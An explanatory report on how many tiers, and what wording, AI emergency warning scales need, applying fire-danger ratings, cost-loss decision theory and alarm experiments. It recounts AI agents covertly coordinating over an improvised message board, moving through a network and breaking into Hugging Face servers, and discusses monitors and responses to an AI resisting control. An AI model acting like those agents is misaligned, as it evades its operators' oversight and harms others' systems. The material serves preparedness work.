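# Choosing the number and wording of tiers in AI emergency warning scales

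## What an emergency tier is and who acts on it

An emergency warning scale sorts a changing danger into a few named levels, so that people who cannot study the danger still know what to do. Fire agencies, health authorities and armed forces use such scales. Researchers, companies and governments are now drawing them up for artificial intelligence, where the danger may be a system that is slipping out of its operators' control or helping someone do serious harm. Whoever sets the level has to decide from uncertain evidence when to warn others, early enough for their response to help but rarely enough that they keep believing the warnings.

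On 27 June 2026, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to suspicious activity during a test of its models. The staff traced it to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools), which were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The people on call decided that the test could continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board a month before the alert, and that the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The alert had reached people with the power to stop the test, but they had to judge for themselves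 whether it was serious enough to do so.

### The parts of a scale

Australia's fire danger ratings are one example of emergency tiers, and millions of people see them on roadside signs and in weather forecasts. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Fire weather services* lists four levels with an instruction for each. Moderate means plan and prepare, High means be ready to act, Extreme means take action now to protect life and property, and Catastrophic means leave bushfire risk areas to survive. When the danger is below Moderate, the sign shows "No rating" and the community doesn't need to take any particular action.

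Each of those four levels is a tier, meaning one level of a warning scale above normal operation. Every tier below the highest, here Moderate, High and Extreme, is an intermediate tier. The word, number or colour that names a tier is its label. The short instruction that goes with it, such as "be ready to act", is its call to action. A threshold is the amount of evidence or danger at which the scale moves from one tier to the next. For Australian fires, the threshold is a value on a Fire Behaviour Index, which determines the rating, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *The Australian Fire Danger Rating System*.

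The rule that OpenAI adopted after the break-in has the same parts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and testing. The threshold is a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The label is "highest-priority alert". The call to action goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default when the evidence stays unclear, and tired on-call staff don't have to invent a standard of proof during an alert.

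Thresholds are the weakest part of most AI schemes because there is no equivalent of the Fire Behaviour Index for a misbehaving model. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Raising a threshold increases the risk of misses, where a real danger gets no alert or no response, while lowering it increases the risk of false alarms. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, adds that staff take longer to decide whether an event counts as an incident when the definition is more complicated, and an attacker can use that time.

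### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system is causing or may soon cause serious harm and people must act quickly to contain it. The definition includes harm that may soon happen because a scale whose lowest tier requires proven harm will do little to prevent a disaster.

Several published definitions are narrower. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines the US federal government, deals with "time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI". Much of the later work deals only with loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where nobody controls the AI and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". That definition suits a paper about catastrophes, but it would come too late as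 the entry point to a warning scale because the easier responses would already have failed.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared definitions of loss of control from AI research and from industries such as aviation and defence and found no consensus in either. They warn that this lack of agreement encourages false alarms over events that fall well short of loss of control. They propose grading events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the highest severity, up to human extinction, so responders can act only on the first two.

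Existing reporting laws offer little help in setting early thresholds. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and found that most of them apply only once harm has happened. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. By contrast, international health rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox at once. This is not a serious flaw in the AI laws, since reporting laws have purposes besides raising an alarm. But if a designer uses a legal trigger as the threshold for an emergency tier, the tier will usually take effect only after harm has happened.

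*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by an aid worker, points out that the first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like a generic outage or security failure, and that AI's role might emerge only later, if at all. People therefore need to be able to declare a tier before they know the cause.

### Responses short of shutdown

Tiers are useful only if there are responses between carrying on as normal and shutting everything down. Many such responses exist for AI, and companies have already used most of them.

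The smallest step is to stop a single task. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes how the company's monitors can halt one conversation when an agent seems to be acting against its user's intentions. The guide also warns that stopping a request does not undo what the agent has already done. The same is true of every larger step.

The next step is closer monitoring, which means watching more of what a system does or sending more of it for review. The system keeps running, but monitoring takes extra computing, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the computing used to run the monitored models.

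Operators can then limit how many people can use the system or how many tools and files it can reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Operators can go further and suspend a service or an activity. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It later halted one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release. Work resumed in stages as each part met the new security rules.

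Isolating computers means disconnecting the machines that run a system from the internet and from other internal networks. The machines may stay on, but the problem cannot spread from them to other computers.

Only a government could order the measures that go beyond these. Gruetzemacher sets out three classes of response to an AI that is deliberately resisting control. Class 0 covers enhanced monitoring, targeted isolation and using other AI systems as a countermeasure. Class 1 adds shutting down networks and denying computing power. Class 2 adds shutting down power supplies and other critical infrastructure, with catastrophic side effects that Gruetzemacher would accept only to avert something worse. In the same paper, Gruetzemacher prefers circuit breakers for accidents, such as automated systems that drive each other into a spiral. These are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading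 on a stock exchange. A circuit breaker trips without anyone reading a label, which is probably the only approach that will work when events unfold in seconds, so the number and wording of tiers matter where a person has to decide.

### Forecasts, event warnings and readiness levels

Warning scales look alike, with their rising colours and stern adjectives, but they answer different questions.

A forecast scale, such as fire danger ratings, grades how bad an event would be if it happened. AFAC, the national council of Australian fire and emergency services, says in its *AFDRS Key Messages* that the ratings "tell you how dangerous a fire could be if one started". The agencies issue them up to four days ahead. An Extreme rating is therefore not a false alarm if nothing burns that day.

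An event scale grades something already under way. The United States has one for cyberattacks, which Matthews summarises in the Newsweek article *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. A yellow incident could have wider consequences, an orange one will probably have a measurable impact on matters such as public safety or the economy, and a black one poses an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives.

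A readiness scale describes how prepared the responders are. DEFCON, the US military's set of alert states, is a famous example. Commanders can raise readiness as a precaution when nothing has happened, and civilians can't tell from a higher state what they should do.

People often mistake one kind of tier for another, and shared labels add to the confusion. "Critical" is the top level of the United Kingdom's terrorism threat scale and also the name of a capability threshold at OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity. An official who knew the word from terrorism alerts could easily have taken this announcement about a model's abilities as news of an attack. Someone who makes the opposite mistake and takes an event warning as a forecast will wait for the event to begin.

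Specialists also mix different kinds of scale. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a colour-coded scale for AI and cites as models the British threat levels, DEFCON and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases, which are three different kinds. The proposed scale starts with worrying behaviour in laboratory experiments and ends with fundamentally compromised control mechanisms, so its lower levels work as a forecast and its top level reports an event. That may be reasonable, but readers would have to know at which level the meaning changes.

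The term "risk tier" is another source of confusion. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, uses it for grades of risk from advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute recommends sorting AI systems into tiers of potential risk, with stricter standards for each, on the pattern of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. These tiers are more like drug classifications than alarms. A system's tier changes when developers learn something new about its abilities, but an emergency can begin at any time with a system in any tier.

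### Operators, officials and the public

An operator is a person who runs or monitors an AI system or its computers and can restrict or stop it. Operators see the evidence first and have the most options. They can end a task, revoke a password, pause a training run or disconnect a machine. They need a call to action specific enough to follow within minutes.

An official is a person in government or company leadership who declares a tier or orders a response to it. Officials rarely see raw evidence, and their tools are slower and less precise. The word they choose also affects how people respond. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues from past crises that the framing of an incident decides whether people see it as an isolated failure or as a threat that calls for an exceptional response. Many officials also know little about the subject at first. After running two simulated AI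 crises, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were convinced that there is a real knowledge gap between AI laboratories and policymakers.

The response a tier can trigger depends on the plans behind it. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and that national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, although California and New York require companies to report incidents. An American official who declared a tier today would have to improvise part of the response.

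The public can do least about a runaway AI system. Fire ratings work as public messages because each one gives households something they can do, and because its meaning can be explained in a sentence a child can follow. NSW RFS, the New South Wales fire service, tells children on a poster that a fire on a Moderate day "can probably be controlled". The equivalent advice for AI might be to stop using a certain service, to expect outages, or to distrust messages that claim to come from the authorities, but it is hard to think of five distinct instructions of that sort.

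One scale may therefore not suit all three audiences. A common scale gives everyone the same words, and AIGI values risk tiers partly because their clear structure can guide developers, regulators and the public. A designer could also keep one set of labels and write a separate call to action for each audience, but the audiences would still share the same thresholds. An operator should pause a test on evidence far too weak for a public announcement, so if the two steps share a tier, either the pause comes too late or the announcement comes too early. Separate scales avoid this problem, but someone has to translate between them correctly under pressure.

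### Counting tiers

Published counts of levels can't be compared directly, because some include the normal state and others don't. A tier is a level above normal operation, so a scale of "normal, amber, red" has two tiers. Psychologists who study staged alarms may call an alarm "four-stage" when one of the stages means that all is well, so it has three tiers. These alarms use more than one alert level to show how likely it is that the danger is real. Australia's "four-level" fire rating has four tiers, because its count leaves out "No rating".

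| Scale | Published description | Normal state | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four-stage" alarm in experiments | Four stages | Included in the four | 3 |
| Australian fire danger ratings (Bureau of Meteorology) | 4 levels | "No rating", left out of the count | 4 |
| US cyber incident scale (Matthews) | Six tiers, level zero to level five | Level zero, included | 5 |
| AI loss-of-control warning levels (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Five warning levels, listed as 0 to 5 | Level 0, left out of the count | 5 |
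| Responses to an AI that resists control (Gruetzemacher) | Three classes, 0 to 2 | None listed | 3 |

A level's number is a poor guide to whether it counts as an emergency tier. Level zero of the American cyber scale covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents, which any large network has every day, so we can fairly treat it as normal. Gruetzemacher's Class 0, however, is a tier because people are already isolating systems at that level.

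## Deriving the number of tiers from the actions available

A tier is worth having only if it leads somebody to do something that the tier below would not. Designing a scale therefore starts with listing actions, before choosing names and colours. The scale's users must be able to take each action immediately, and each must differ from the others in the disruption it causes or the harm it prevents. An operator's list might run from carrying on as normal to shutting down every running copy, or instance, of a model. "Stay vigilant" doesn't belong on the list, because nobody can tell whether an operator has done it.

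The list of available actions will usually be longer than the scale should be, because some actions are never the best choice, however likely the danger is. Meteorologists developed a way to calculate which actions to remove. Australian focus groups did something similar by intuition when they merged fire danger levels that shared an action.

### One response or none

Take the simplest case, where an operator can either respond or not. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss over and above what a correct response would have cost. An operator who responds loses F if there is no danger, which has probability 1 − p. One who doesn't respond loses M if the danger is real. Responding is cheaper on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

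p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm, the operator should respond once the probability of an emergency reaches 50 per cent. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to one in eleven, or 9.1 per cent. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) derives the same figure for escalating cybersecurity alerts. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and an operator who follows the rule will correctly respond to many alerts that turn out to be false.

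Forecasters call this the cost-loss model. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, credit it to papers by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. In *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, Thompson (1972) recommends protection when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss if bad weather strikes someone unprotected. This agrees with the version above because a false alarm wastes C and a miss costs L minus the C that protection would have cost anyway, so F + M equals L. The same ratio applies to a chatbot's answers. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a system must either release an answer that may be faulty or pay for a human to review it. It should pay when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by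 the loss that review would prevent.

The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, so it is a poor guide for anyone who could not survive a run of losses. Thompson expected businesses with limited capital to protect themselves at lower probabilities than the rule requires. For rain forecasts in Seattle, a cautious user whose C/L ratio was 40 per cent would act at a forecast probability of 25 per cent rather than 40 per cent. The case for caution is stronger with AI emergencies, because no one will face enough catastrophes for the losses to average out.

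### Several responses

Thompson's report also covers people with more than two options, such as an airport that can take greater precautions as the forecast worsens. The user lists the expense of each decision in each kind of weather, weights each expense by the probability of that weather, and picks the decision with the lowest total. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, apply the same principle to any number of warning levels. They split each loss into the cost of protection, which people pay whatever happens, and the damage that occurs despite it.

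For a danger that is either real or not, this gives every action an expected cost of

C + pR,

where C is the action's own cost and R is the loss that remains if the danger is real. On a graph of cost against p, each action is a straight line. Carrying on starts at zero and climbs steeply, while a shutdown starts high and barely rises. At any value of p the best action is the one whose line is lowest, and the thresholds are the points where the lowest line changes. Between two neighbouring actions, the threshold is the extra cost of the stronger one divided by the extra harm it prevents.

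The numbers in the following example are fictional, and only their proportions matter.

| Action | C | R | Expected cost at p = 2% | at 10% | at 30% | at 60% | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | below 5% |
| Monitor more closely | 1 | 85 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 26.5 | 52.0 | never |
| Restrict access | 2 | 60 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 5% to 20% |
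| Suspend the service | 10 | 20 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 20% to 40% |
| Shut down all instances | 16 | 5 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 19.0 | above 40% |

Restricting access costs 2 units more than carrying on and prevents 40 units of harm, so it becomes worthwhile at a probability of 2/40, or 5 per cent. Suspension costs another 8 units and prevents another 40, which gives a threshold of 20 per cent. Shutdown costs 6 more and prevents 15 more, which gives a threshold of 40 per cent. These three thresholds define three tiers above normal operation.

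Closer monitoring does not need its own tier because, although it costs little and does some good, it is never the best action. It beats carrying on only when p is above 6.7 per cent, but restricting access is better than monitoring whenever p is above 4 per cent. Below 4 per cent, carrying on is better than either. Designers can find such actions without drawing a graph by listing the actions from lowest to highest cost and calculating the threshold for moving from each one to the next. If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the action between the two drops out.

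A separate tier for suspension is justified, but only narrowly. Without it, operators would go straight from restricting access to a full shutdown at about 25 per cent. Omitting the tier adds the most cost at that point, but only about 2.2 units, and it adds none at 20 or 40 per cent. The case for the tier also depends on good estimates, because if the cost of a shutdown fell from 16 units to 13, there would be no range in which suspension had the lowest cost. Few AI companies can estimate the cost of a shutdown that closely.

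People who disagree about how harmful an AI emergency would be can still agree on the number of tiers, provided they agree on what each action costs and what share of the harm it prevents. Suppose a critic thinks an emergency would be ten times as harmful as the table assumes, and multiplies every R by ten. The thresholds fall to 0.5, 2 and 4 per cent, but there are still three of them, and monitoring is still excluded.

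The probability p is the hardest number to carry over from weather to AI. Thompson could compare more than 50,000 forecasts with the weather that followed. Economou and colleagues used a winter of rainfall records from Devon to correct the raw output of a forecasting system, which had overstated the chance of the heaviest rain. Companies may collect enough routine security alerts to check and correct their estimates for those alerts, but they have seen very few real AI emergencies, so an operator who puts the danger at 20 per cent is largely guessing. The thresholds are still useful for deciding which actions should have a tier. For daily use, somebody has to translate them into events that a person or a monitor can observe, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it.

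### Tiers that the arithmetic would remove

Working scales often contain levels that this method would merge or delete, because people chose the levels before estimating the costs. Thompson uses a table of airport expenses as one example, as does Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972). The table has five categories of cloud height and visibility, which the US National Weather Service had already chosen when an aeronautics professor consulted aircraft operators to estimate what each combination of forecast and weather would cost them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the costs of acting on a category 2 forecast and a category 3 forecast are the same in three of the five weather categories and differ by 0.05 in the other two, so an airport that treated the two forecasts alike would lose almost nothing.

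A tier can also fail because the evidence never gets strong enough to reach it. Economou and colleagues drew up two loss tables for the four British weather warning colours, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster who fears embarrassment. The forecaster's table heavily penalises a false red warning. By its figures, red is a better choice than amber only if the probability of the heaviest rain is above two-thirds. The forecasts were never that certain, so the forecaster would never issue a red warning. Under the public's table, the same forecasts made red the best choice for the three wettest of the eight forecast categories. A shutdown tier for AI that required near-certainty would likewise never be used. Designers should check whether any evidence they are likely to see in time could reach each threshold.

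The example also shows that the right number of tiers depends on whose costs go into the table. *Predictability and economic value* similarly points out that a forecast's value depends on each user's cost-loss ratio, so no single score can show how useful it is to everyone. An operator who can restart a service in an hour and a minister who must explain the closure of a hospital system have different costs, so they probably need different numbers of tiers.

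Probability thresholds can fall from tier to tier, although they rise in the fictional example. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes an imaginary town with three flood warnings. Yellow means at least a 50 per cent chance that the river will top 3 metres and flood a causeway, which calls for detour signs. Orange means at least a 25 per cent chance of 4 metres, which closes the primary school. For red, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of 6 metres, which would cut off a third of the town and justifies evacuation. The required probability falls because each colour refers to a worse flood, and the townspeople judge a miss to be as bad as a false alarm for yellow, three times as bad for orange and four times as bad for red. An AI scale could work this way if its tiers stood for different events, such as a leaked password, a stolen model and an attack on a power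 grid, though each tier would still need its own action.

### Monitoring and the value of information

The main objection to this method is that it treats every decision as final, when real operators can look again in an hour. Closer monitoring fails in the table because its benefit is fixed at 15 units of prevented harm, but people monitor a system mainly to find out whether they need to do something else.

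Doctors have the same problem when choosing between treating a patient, withholding treatment and ordering a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

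A monitoring tier can pass the same test. Suppose operators receive 1,000 alerts, each with a 5 per cent chance of being real, so that 50 are real and 950 are not. At that probability, carrying on and restricting access each lead to an average loss of 5 units per alert. Suppose also that running a closer check on an alert adds 1 unit of loss, and that waiting for the result adds another 10 units if the danger is real. The check flags 90 per cent of real dangers and 10 per cent of harmless events.

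Out of 1,000 alerts, monitoring will flag 45 real dangers and 95 harmless events. About 32 per cent of the flagged alerts are real, so the operators suspend the service for all 140. They keep it running after the other 860, of which only five are real. Checks and waiting account for 1,500 units of loss, suspensions and the harm they fail to prevent for 2,300, and the five missed dangers for 500. The average loss is 4.3 units per alert, compared with 5 without monitoring, which justifies giving monitoring its own tier.

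With these figures, checking first gives the lowest expected loss when the probability that the danger is real is between about 4 and 43 per cent, and restriction and suspension come after the check. But this result depends heavily on how good the check is and how fast the danger develops. A poor check, which flags 60 per cent of real dangers and 40 per cent of harmless events, raises the expected loss to 6.1 units per alert, so the operators would do better without it. If waiting adds 30 units of harm instead of 10, even the good check is never the best first step. A monitoring tier therefore suits dangers that develop over days, such as a model that behaves oddly in tests, much better than an agent that is already copying itself to other machines.

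Engineers have worked out the same trade-off for ageing bridges. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, compare the cost of closing a bridge now with the cost of keeping it open until the next decision. The cost of waiting includes the risk of a collapse in the meantime, but it also allows for the better decision the manager can make with new sensor readings. Their method recalculates the warning threshold after each set of readings, and they show that this does at least as well as any fixed threshold. A computer can do this easily, but people who have to memorise and rehearse a scale need fixed thresholds, so they give up some of the benefit.

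The value of waiting also depends on whether the danger might go away. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) assumes that a crisis will come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption may be fair for the approach to Pearl Harbor, which the paper revisits. It would be a bad one for a software monitor, because many of its alerts have innocent causes, and checking first can show that no response is needed.

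A monitoring tier should therefore come with a question, a deadline and a next step for each answer. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its highest-priority alerts has all three. If people are only told to watch more closely, and no finding would make them act, the tier is again the useless row in the table.

### What an extra tier costs

The arithmetic so far can never give a reason not to add a tier, because adding an action to the list either lowers the cost of the best choice or leaves it unchanged. Economou and colleagues therefore recommend a large set of actions as a way to get more benefit from a warning system. Reasons to limit the number of tiers have to come from the people who run the scale.

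Each extra tier adds another threshold to argue about. Taggart and Wilke point out that when the criteria are vague, two forecasters who agree exactly on the probabilities can still issue different warnings. Each threshold also requires loss estimates. A full loss table for four warnings and four kinds of weather has 16 entries. Economou and colleagues thought that was too many to ask anyone for, so they used a formula with five adjustable numbers instead.

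Performance targets can shift a warning threshold without anybody deciding to move it. According to Taggart and colleagues, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to warn of at least 70 per cent of dangerous fire weather while keeping false alarms to at most 40 per cent of warnings. A forecaster who has caught plenty of events but issued too many false alarms by late in the year would have the best chance of meeting both targets by warning only when almost certain. Each additional tier with its own targets adds another threshold that could shift in this way.

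People may also misread the extra tier or forget what it requires, and somebody has to train them and run drills. Experiments with staged alarms measure how well people respond to different numbers of levels, so designers can use the results to estimate how often a new tier would cause mistakes.

A tier is worth adding only if its expected saving exceeds the losses from the disputes, mistakes and training it brings. Suppose that a company receives 100 alerts a year and that ten of them fall between 20 and 40 per cent, evenly spread. The suspension tier saves about 1.1 units on each of those ten and nothing on the rest, or 11 units a year. But an operator who suspends the service at 60 per cent, when a shutdown was the right response, loses 3 units through a mistake that would be impossible without the suspension tier. Four such mistakes a year would lose 12 units, more than the tier saves,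 even before counting the cost of training.

The test is harder to pass when the danger is more severe. If the harm is ten times as great but the burden of each response is unchanged, the suspension tier still reduces losses by at most 2.2 units on any alert, and only at probabilities between 2 and 4 per cent, so few alerts will benefit. The same mistake at 60 per cent now adds 84 units of loss instead of 3. For the gravest AI emergencies, a designer should therefore leave out a tier just below shutdown unless operators can reliably tell the two apart.

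## How operators respond to alarms with one to four tiers

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how many alert levels help people respond correctly to an imperfect alarm. Typically, a student does sums or steers a cursor while an alarm monitors a separate process, and the researchers count how often the student acts on real and on false alerts. Two or three tiers usually work better than a single tier that goes off at the slightest sign of trouble. But people seem to reduce the extra tiers to a choice between acting and ignoring, and a single tier that goes off only on stronger evidence may work at least as well.

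### Why people ignore single-tier alarms

Designers usually set the threshold of a single-tier alarm low, because they fear a miss more than a false alarm. The price is a low positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define it as

positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms),

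where a hit is an alert about a real danger. The value depends on how common the danger is as well as on how good the alarm is, so an excellent detector of a rare danger can still produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that a monitor checks 100,000 actions by AI agents, and that one in 1,000 is dangerous. The monitor detects 90 per cent of the dangerous actions and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 of the 100 dangerous actions and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 1.8 per cent of its 5,085 alerts will be real, and an operator will see about 55 false alarms for each real danger. Even a monitor that caught all 100 dangerous actions would raise that share only to 2 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

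The number of alerts is also a problem. If the monitor made those checks in a week, it would send an alert every two minutes on average. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guide that recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. Some plants have had far more alarms than the imaginary monitor would produce. After one incident, investigators at the oil company Esso counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

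People who hear many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues measured it with 56 students in a simulated chemical plant. For every student, the alarm caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40 per cent of sound ones. Only the frequency of faults differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. By the second block of 100 decisions, students answered almost every alarm if at least 70 per cent were real. If only 10 per cent were real, they answered about 16 per cent of alarms.

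These averages combine different strategies. Among the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them and three answered nearly all. The other 16 answered some and ignored others, often responding at a rate somewhat above the share that was real. Matching responses to that share, known as probability matching, leads to more mistakes than ignoring every alarm when most alarms are false. If 30 per cent of alarms are real and nobody can tell which, a person who answers 30 per cent of them at random will be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a person who ignores them all.

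The students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, so those who ignored a mostly false alarm were making the right choice. For an operator guarding against an AI emergency, the two errors are not equally bad. By the F/(F + M) rule, even an alert with a 1.8 per cent chance of being real deserves a response if a miss is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm. Operators who accept that argument may still struggle to act on it after dozens of false alarms.

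### Splitting the alerts into two tiers

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed staged alarms as a remedy in *Likelihood alarm displays* (1988), so that people could save their attention for the alerts that most deserve it. In the usual version, the designer keeps the old threshold and adds a second, higher one, so that strong evidence triggers a red alert and weaker evidence a yellow one. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) that, in the 1988 experiment, staged alerts helped people respond correctly when their other task was difficult but did not improve their performance on that other task. Only four people took part, so the result mainly showed that larger experiments were worth running.

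*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes an earlier experiment, one of several run by researchers in Berlin. Some participants had a single-tier alarm whose alerts were real 43 per cent of the time, and they answered about 70 per cent of all its alerts. Others had a two-tier alarm with the same lower threshold. Its red alerts were real 88 per cent of the time and its yellow warnings 29 per cent of the time. Participants answered 99 per cent of the red alerts and 31 per cent of the yellow warnings.

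The cry-wolf effect had moved to the yellow tier, where ignoring an alert is more often correct. Over both tiers, people answered only 47 per cent of alerts. If they could not tell real alerts from false ones within a tier, going from one tier to two would on average have cut needless responses from about 27 to 13, but it would also have slightly reduced the number of real alerts they answered, from about 20 of the 29 to 18 or 19.

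A two-tier alarm also did well in a simulated nuclear control room. *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) tested 60 students, who responded to an alert by opening a set of indicators and diagnosing the fault. Single-tier alerts were real half the time. With two tiers, an "Alarm" was real 90 per cent of the time and a "Warning" 10 per cent. The researchers scored how well students chose which alerts to answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the first of two possible faults, the average score was 0.47 with one tier and 0.92 with two.

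However, the students tended to skip the "Warning" messages, which sometimes made the next alert harder to judge because the first fault could make the readings for the second misleading. The same could happen to an AI operator who dismisses a low-tier alert about an agent's unusual network traffic. When a second alert arrives about a password, the operator will lack the context that would have made it alarming.

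### Adding a third tier

Wiczorek and colleagues compared alarms with one, two and three tiers by dividing 44 students among them. The students did two jobs on one screen in a simulated chemical plant. They calculated how much of each chemical to order and watched an automatic check on containers of the finished product. About six containers passed each minute. The students had five seconds to decide whether to click "repair", with no evidence except the alarm.

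The two jobs competed because both affected the students' pay. Students earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points each time they missed a fault or repaired a container that had none. Each point was worth two euro cents. Before the main test, the students practised on 100 containers and heard a sound after every mistake. The researchers then told them how often each kind of alert was real.

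All three alarms distinguished faulty containers from sound ones equally well, and each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. They differed only in how they divided those alerts into tiers. In the three-tier alarm, yellow meant that the molecular weight of the product was "potentially too high", amber meant "probably too high" and red meant "too high".

| Alarm | Alert | Share that is real | Alerts answered |
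|---|---|---|---|
| One tier | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two tiers | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two tiers | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three tiers | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three tiers | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three tiers | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two tiers than with one, and fewer again with three. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs. The numbers of misses and correct chemical orders did not differ significantly between the three alarms.

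Wiczorek and colleagues doubted that the third tier produced the benefit. Students with three tiers treated yellow almost like green, the signal that all was well, and they responded to most amber alerts and all red ones. They may have used only the threshold between yellow and amber to decide whether to act or ignore the signal. If so, a single-tier alarm with its threshold at that point would work just as well.

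The stated predictive values are enough to calculate what each strategy would achieve. Of the 100 containers, 30 are faulty. About 14 of these trigger red alerts, 9 amber and 6 yellow, and the alarm misses one. Another 2 red, 9 amber and 28 yellow alerts are false.

| Alerts the operator answers | Misses | False alarms | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Red | 16 | 2 | 18 |
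| Red and amber | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 1 | 39 | 40 |

Operators make about 18 wrong decisions whether they respond only to red alarms or to both red and amber. They miss more than half of the faults if they respond only to red, but fewer than a quarter if they also respond to amber. Counting errors alone makes the two strategies look equally good, but few people responsible for a dangerous system would agree. Responding to amber as well is better whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

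Yellow alerts are real only 18 per cent of the time, so there are about 4.6 false alarms (0.82/0.18) for every real one. Responding to them is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The experiment penalized both errors equally, so the students were right to ignore yellow. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring yellow would be a serious mistake, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would still do so.

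Splitting the old yellow tier seems to have helped because it separated out alerts that were so rarely real that students consistently ignored them. Students with two tiers answered 12 of the 52 yellow alerts. By the same arithmetic, assuming they couldn't tell which were real, they would have made about 23 wrong decisions on average, compared with about 19 for students with three tiers. The two-tier students could also have limited their errors to 18 by answering only red alerts.

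### A stricter single tier and a fourth tier

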